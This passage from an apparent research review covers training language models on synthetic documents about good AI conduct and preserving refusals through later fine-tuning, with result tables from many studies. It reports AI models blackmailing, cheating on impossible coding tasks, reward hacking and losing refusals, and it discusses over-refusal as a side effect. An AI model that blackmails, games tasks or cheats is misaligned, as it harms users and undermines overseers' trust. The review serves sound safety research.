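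- **Agentic tasks.** These tests gave the models opportunities to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding problems. On average, the three models did equally well.

On every chat test, both sets of documents led to scores at least as good as no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which would then learn good behaviour faster during RL. That could also explain why the bad documents helped in *Alignment Pretraining*. In most chat tests, continued RL improved behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

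In a blackmail scenario, one of the seven chat tests, the good documents did lead to better behaviour than the bad ones. Anthropic also reports its largest gains on this kind of test. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do, and blackmail may be unusually sensitive to training on text about AI.

### Google DeepMind found knowledge easier to teach than conduct

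Google DeepMind followed the method of Li and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash. It generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, then trained on conversations that demonstrate those traits. Four tests of the result covered a therapist's response to a delusional client, rule-breaking under pressure to perform, an AI agent facing a threat to its autonomy, and a five-turn conversation with an auditor who tries to provoke a lapse.

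The conversations improved all four results. The documents improved most of them, often on top of what the conversations had achieved, but not all.

The team spent weeks on document training without any benefit before it got even these results, and its models often lost general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a fine-tuned one seemed to help, because a pretrained model hasn't yet learned conversational skills that the documents could erase. A fuller description of the traits, including how to weigh them against one another and when not to apply them, also seemed to help. The team didn't test these changes separately.

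Its early models learned to describe good conduct before they practised it. When asked an open question such as "What are three important values?", they gave answers that matched the intended traits, but they didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. Documents taught this knowledge of the traits much more effectively than conversations did. A developer who tested only what a model knows about its spec could therefore conclude too early that the training had worked.

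### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training barely touches, so the effect of the documents is easier to isolate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, on either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, both encouraging this compassion. They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated instructions and scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

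| Unrelated examples afterwards | Score after documents | Score after question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 unrelated examples, the documents' advantage over the pairs had disappeared. Both models still ended with higher scores than the pairs had produced at first, so the training had kept some of its effect. The original advantage may be partly due to quantity, because the model learned from about 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.1 million) as of answers (0.19 million).

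Another reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the main set of documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared three models as document writers, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for a Grok model's and 38.4% for a Claude model's. Gemini's higher score could be due to the judge favouring answers that discuss animals the way it does.

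### A few clear counterexamples

The dispatch experiments by Baines and colleagues show more precisely how later training can override documents. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One version's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other's described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both versions then trained on 8,192 examples in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

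When the charter and the price later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that contradicted the documents. After that, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

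The odds formula makes this less surprising. The 8,028 ambiguous examples don't change the odds, and adding more wouldn't either. If each of the other 164 examples is just 1.1 times as likely under the rival rule, together they multiply that rule's odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. The real models changed less than this, but a few examples that clearly favour one explanation can evidently outweigh a large collection of documents.

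In conversation, the altered charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so routine questions would not have revealed the change.

The Qwen experiment showed the same weakness in milder form when conversations that violated the spec replaced some of the original ones. With 2% replaced, the misconduct rate of the Qwen2.5 model trained on both documents and conversations rose from 6% to 31%, while a model trained without the documents reached 65%. With 20% replaced, the model trained on both returned to 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations were replaced.

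Documents also failed to reliably teach rules that the later examples left out. GLM-4.5-Air trained on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and it learned all five perfectly with or without the documents. The documents raised its compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents' worked cases of those two rules, so part of the benefit apparently came from the worked cases rather than the explanation of the rules.

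In another test, the team invented a programming language, "Python 4", and fine-tuned models on solutions that used only half of its unusual features. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the other features less, with the largest model's rate falling from about 75% to 50%. The models may have learned to leave those features out because the solutions never contained them.

### Why the results differ

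The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them is clean. The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Subject of the documents | Amount | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AI systems making good choices | 0.5–5.5 billion tokens | General and safety SFT, preference training | Large gain on two-option questions |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | 41 million | Conversations that follow the spec | Large gain as an email agent |
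| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, stories | Up to 350 million | Chat data, then RL for harmlessness | Large gain on blackmail |
| OpenAI | AI systems making good choices | 340 million | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety data | Little effect on realistic tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Not published | General SFT, conversations showing the traits | Gain on most tests |
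| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion for animals | 5 million | Unrelated instructions | Lead over conversations lost |

Later training is a more likely cause of OpenAI's result than the amount of data, since Anthropic used a similar amount. Li and colleagues designed their documents to help a model interpret example conversations, but OpenAI deliberately left such conversations out. OpenAI's RL on maths and code also didn't reward the models for using what was in the documents, whereas Anthropic's RL rewarded the conduct that its documents described.

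Experiments by Baines and colleagues support this explanation. They trained a Gemma model on the charter documents and then on the ambiguous dispatch task. The documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after RL without written-out reasoning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

The subject of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about various AI systems, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Li and colleagues wrote about the character or principles of the model they were training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare alone. But Anthropic's first set of stories reduced misconduct even though it was about fictional AI systems, so the documents don't have to be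 about the model being trained.

The rest of the mixture is another possible explanation. OpenAI trained on the synthetic documents alone at this stage. Baines and colleagues mixed theirs with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the documents made up about 1% of the data when spread throughout training. None of these studies shows whether adding ordinary text makes the documents' lessons last longer.

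Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains why their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. They added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the earlier study started from base models. Google DeepMind's difficulties with fine-tuned starting points fit this view, as does an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good character. They hoped the documents would keep a model that learned to cheat on tasks from becoming worse in other ways, but they did not.

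Some of the disagreement may come from training settings that nobody has identified. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice inside that context and tested it outside. The method reduced the rate of harmful advice from 49% to 21% in a model with 120 billion parameters, but it did not work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A plain instruction in the system prompt during fine-tuning, with no documents, reduced harmful advice even more.

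## How much safety data do later rounds of fine-tuning need?

In several experiments, between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, or about 1% to 10% of the training mix, kept a model largely safe through a later round of fine-tuning. The content of the examples mattered more than their number. With one safety example per 100 task examples, one public safety dataset cut a model's harmful answers by nearly two thirds, while another nearly tripled them.

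### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Companies often adapt a finished model to a task such as coding by fine-tuning it on their own examples. This data usually contains no harmful requests, so the training loss doesn't penalise the model if it stops refusing them. The model may then lose its refusal behaviour as its weights change, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless. After they fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems, its attack success rate was 66.0%. The rate was 46.4% when they used coding examples instead, and only 6.2% when the task was labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

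A simplified calculation shows why a little safety data can help. Let g be the gradient of the task loss, s the gradient of the loss on safety examples, λ the weight given to those examples, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One small step changes the safety loss by roughly:

change in safety loss ≈ −η × (g · s + λ‖s‖²)

Without safety data, λ is zero, and the safety loss rises whenever g · s is negative, which means the task pulls the weights away from safe answers. The second term always lowers the loss. For example, if g · s is −0.02 and ‖s‖² is 0.5, a λ of 0.04 is enough to cancel the increase. A safety example that the model already answers as intended has a gradient near zero, so it contributes little until the model starts to forget.

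Some harmless data weakens refusals more directly. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it comply with harmful ones.

The learning rate and the starting model also affect how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *DataRx* fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate generally improved task scores but weakened safety much more, so a customer who tunes only for accuracy could weaken safety without knowing it. Mistral 7B, which already had an attack success rate of 65.5% on one test, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

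### Newly added safety can be fragile

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers removed refusals from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trained four versions of the altered model to avoid harmful answers. The training signal came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Next, they fine-tuned each version on 400 harmless conversations and scored its answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).

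All four versions lost their new safety. One went from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from 0.08 to 0.91. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which still had its ordinary safety training, went only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training overrode the small low-rank update that contained the new safety, but they haven't tested this. The four versions had also learned a different behaviour, rarely refusing harmful requests outright and instead reinterpreting them, giving empty answers or producing broken text.

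The original model did not stay stable when a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, and its score rose to 0.86. Longer training on harmless tasks can also make it less stable. In *GR-SAP*, such training raised its average rate of harmful answers from 3.7% to 6.3%.

### Generative replay

One way to prevent forgetting is to mix the model's original safety examples into the new data, but developers rarely publish them, even when they release the model's weights. *GR-SAP* has the model generate a substitute, a method called generative replay:

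1. For each of 38 harm topics, the model writes 512 requests of the kind it would refuse.
2. Filters remove near-duplicates, requests that stray from the topic, and text that is unusually predictable or garbled.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and a safety classifier flags unsafe answers.
4. The model receives each request that led to an unsafe answer again, this time with an instruction to refuse. The refusal replaces the unsafe answer.
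5. The researchers mix the results into the task data, with equal numbers of revised and originally safe answers where there are enough of both.

Generating the set takes about 13 minutes on one GPU, and a developer can reuse it for other tasks.

The paper explains when such a substitute should work. Let x be a request and y an answer. The original safety data C and the substitute Ĉ are:

- C(x, y) = D(x) × μ(y | x)
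- Ĉ(x, y) = D̂(x) × P(y | x)

D and D̂ are the distributions of requests, μ is the distribution of answers in the original data, and P is the model's own distribution of answers. The difference between the two datasets splits into two parts:

KL(C ‖ Ĉ) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + average over D of KL(μ(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

The first part is small if the model writes requests like those it trained on, and the second is small if it learned the original answers well. If the substitute makes up a share r of the mix, fine-tuning minimises:

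task loss + λ × loss on the substitute, where λ = r ÷ (1 − r)

With the default r of 0.1, λ is about 0.11. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests. The figures after fine-tuning are also averaged over five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With generated data |
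|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

All four models were safer after fine-tuning than before. OLMo 2 is the only one whose original safety data is public, and replaying that data led to 0.6% harmful answers, about the same as with the substitute. Task accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, although Mistral's score on one common-sense test dropped from 82.4% to 73.1%.

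For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from correcting the model's mistakes. Replaying what the model already did, using unprocessed data, lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Filtering the requests and discarding unsafe answers brought the rate to 5.0%, while replacing the unsafe answers with refusals brought it to 0.6%.

These results may overstate the gain in safety, because the same classifier selected the answers to revise and scored the final models. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal. They counted it as a failure when Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many developers would allow. Training a model to refuse such requests could lower its harm score but make it less useful.

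Harm sometimes rose steeply at larger values of r. After training on school maths, Llama 3 gave harmful answers on one test 0.9% of the time with r at 0.1, but 8.1% of the time with r near 0.3. The researchers suspect that the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that the revised refusals run out, since unsafe answers typically make up less than 10% of the generated set. A larger sample may then consist mostly of requests that the model already handled well.

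### Choosing refusals from every category of harm

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which existing safety examples are most useful. They sorted 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. For each type, they added 50 examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mix. Examples that refused harmful requests reduced harm the most.

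Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, therefore selects refusals of harmful requests and spreads them across categories of harm. One version draws equally from each category, and another picks the refusals most similar to reference examples of each category. The table gives the average harm score on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety data, the average was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals, drawn equally | Refusals, picked by similarity |
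|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Pham and colleagues report in their abstract that 0.05% additional data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%. This matches the fall from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, so the published 0.05% appears to be ten times too low. The 41% is the drop in the average severity score, not in the number of harmful answers. It also comes from a single selection, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples.

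Careful selection of safety examples helped most when few were used. With 1,000 examples, random selection worked almost as well. Over-refusal rose as the team added more examples, so a developer who can reach the same harm score with fewer may also avoid some needless refusals.

### Why some safety data makes a model less safe

*DataRx* also proposes selecting examples based on what the model gets wrong. In a preliminary test, the researchers paired every harmful request with the same fixed refusal. Training on requests that the model had previously answered unsafely protected it better than training on requests it had already refused, as the gradient calculation would suggest.

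To rank examples more finely, they compare the answer in the dataset with the model's own answer to the same request:

score = R(request, dataset's answer) − R(request, model's answer)

R measures how much closer the model's internal representation of the pair is to typical refusals than to typical harmful answers. A high score means the dataset contains a refusal where the model would have complied. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning with one safety example per 100 task examples, averaged over three safety tests and seven tasks. The rows for balanced refusals use Pham and colleagues' method.

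| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, highest scores | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, highest scores | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

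Depending on the task, 1% is only about 70 to 100 examples. That many random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, while the same number from BeaverTails made them all less safe.

A published example with a very low score, a request about tampering with somebody's food, shows how this can happen. The model refused the request, but the answer in the safety dataset complies, so training on this example would teach the model to comply. Restricting BeaverTails to refusals removed most of the damage for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but both models still ended up less safe than with no safety data. Choosing the refusals by score made the models safer.

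The requests in BeaverTails are still useful if they are paired with better answers. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 of them, for roughly $0.70. Models trained on samples of these refusals were safer than models trained on examples that BeaverTails labels safe.

In *DataRx*, the effect of a larger share of safety data also depended on the dataset. When the task was school maths, a few Aegis examples sharply reduced ASR, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk they covered. Safety worsened as the share of random BeaverTails examples grew.

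Even a large amount of general safety data may not correct a fault it doesn't cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines models that learn behaviour suited to one setting, such as research, and then apply it where privacy matters. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the task data, did not reliably prevent this in any of the four models tested.

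Developers can remove task examples instead of adding safety ones. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless examples by how far they shift a model's internal representations towards compliance. On several tests, models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the original models. However, developers may have to discard examples that are useful for the task.

### Replay compared with other methods

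The field of continual learning has developed several remedies for catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues tested six of them on their safety-trained Llama 2 model. The three replay-type methods kept a memory of refusals equal in size to 5% of the task data. The table shows ASR after fine-tuning on each task.

| Method | How it protects earlier training | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
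| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Replays refusals and the safe model's token scores | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Replays refusals and partly unlearns at each step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Uses refusals to correct each training step | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Keeps internal representations of task data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
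| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights important for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | Merges the safe and fine-tuned models afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

DER stores the safe model's score for every possible next token, not just the words of a refusal. It penalises the squared difference between those scores and the new model's. A-GEM acts only when g · s is negative, in which case it replaces g with:

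g − (g · s ÷ ‖s‖²) × s

The corrected gradient no longer has any component that would raise the safety loss, at least for a small step.

The methods that used stored refusals gave the most consistent protection but somewhat reduced task performance. The maths score was 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.0% with DER. Refresh learning lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%.

The researchers measured over-refusal for only three methods, and only in a harder test in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. One of the three, Lisa, is an earlier method that also trains on safety examples. In the table below, the first two columns show averages across the three tasks, and the last shows ASR on the maths task when 20% of the data was harmful.

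| Method | ASR, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data | ASR on maths task, 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.6% | 1.1% | 83.3% |
| DER | 3.3% | 13.1% | 3.5% |
| Lisa | 3.2% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 2.2% | 55.6% |

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) looks best when 10% of the data is harmful, because it kept both rates low without storing any safety examples, but its protection collapsed at 20%. The paper reports identical attack success rates for LwF with and without harmful data on all three tasks, so some of those figures may be misplaced.

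Mixing in safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues did, led to an average ASR of 6.5% when 10% of the data was harmful. DER, a more elaborate form of replay, led to an ASR about three percentage points lower. It also worked with far fewer stored examples. On the maths task, the ASR was 3.5% with 50 stored examples (1% of the task data), compared with 2.3% with 250.

DER may over-refuse more because its memory contained only refusals, whereas half of the model's original safety data consisted of harmless requests with full answers. Storing both kinds of example might preserve the model's willingness to answer as well as its refusals, but Alssum and colleagues did not test this.
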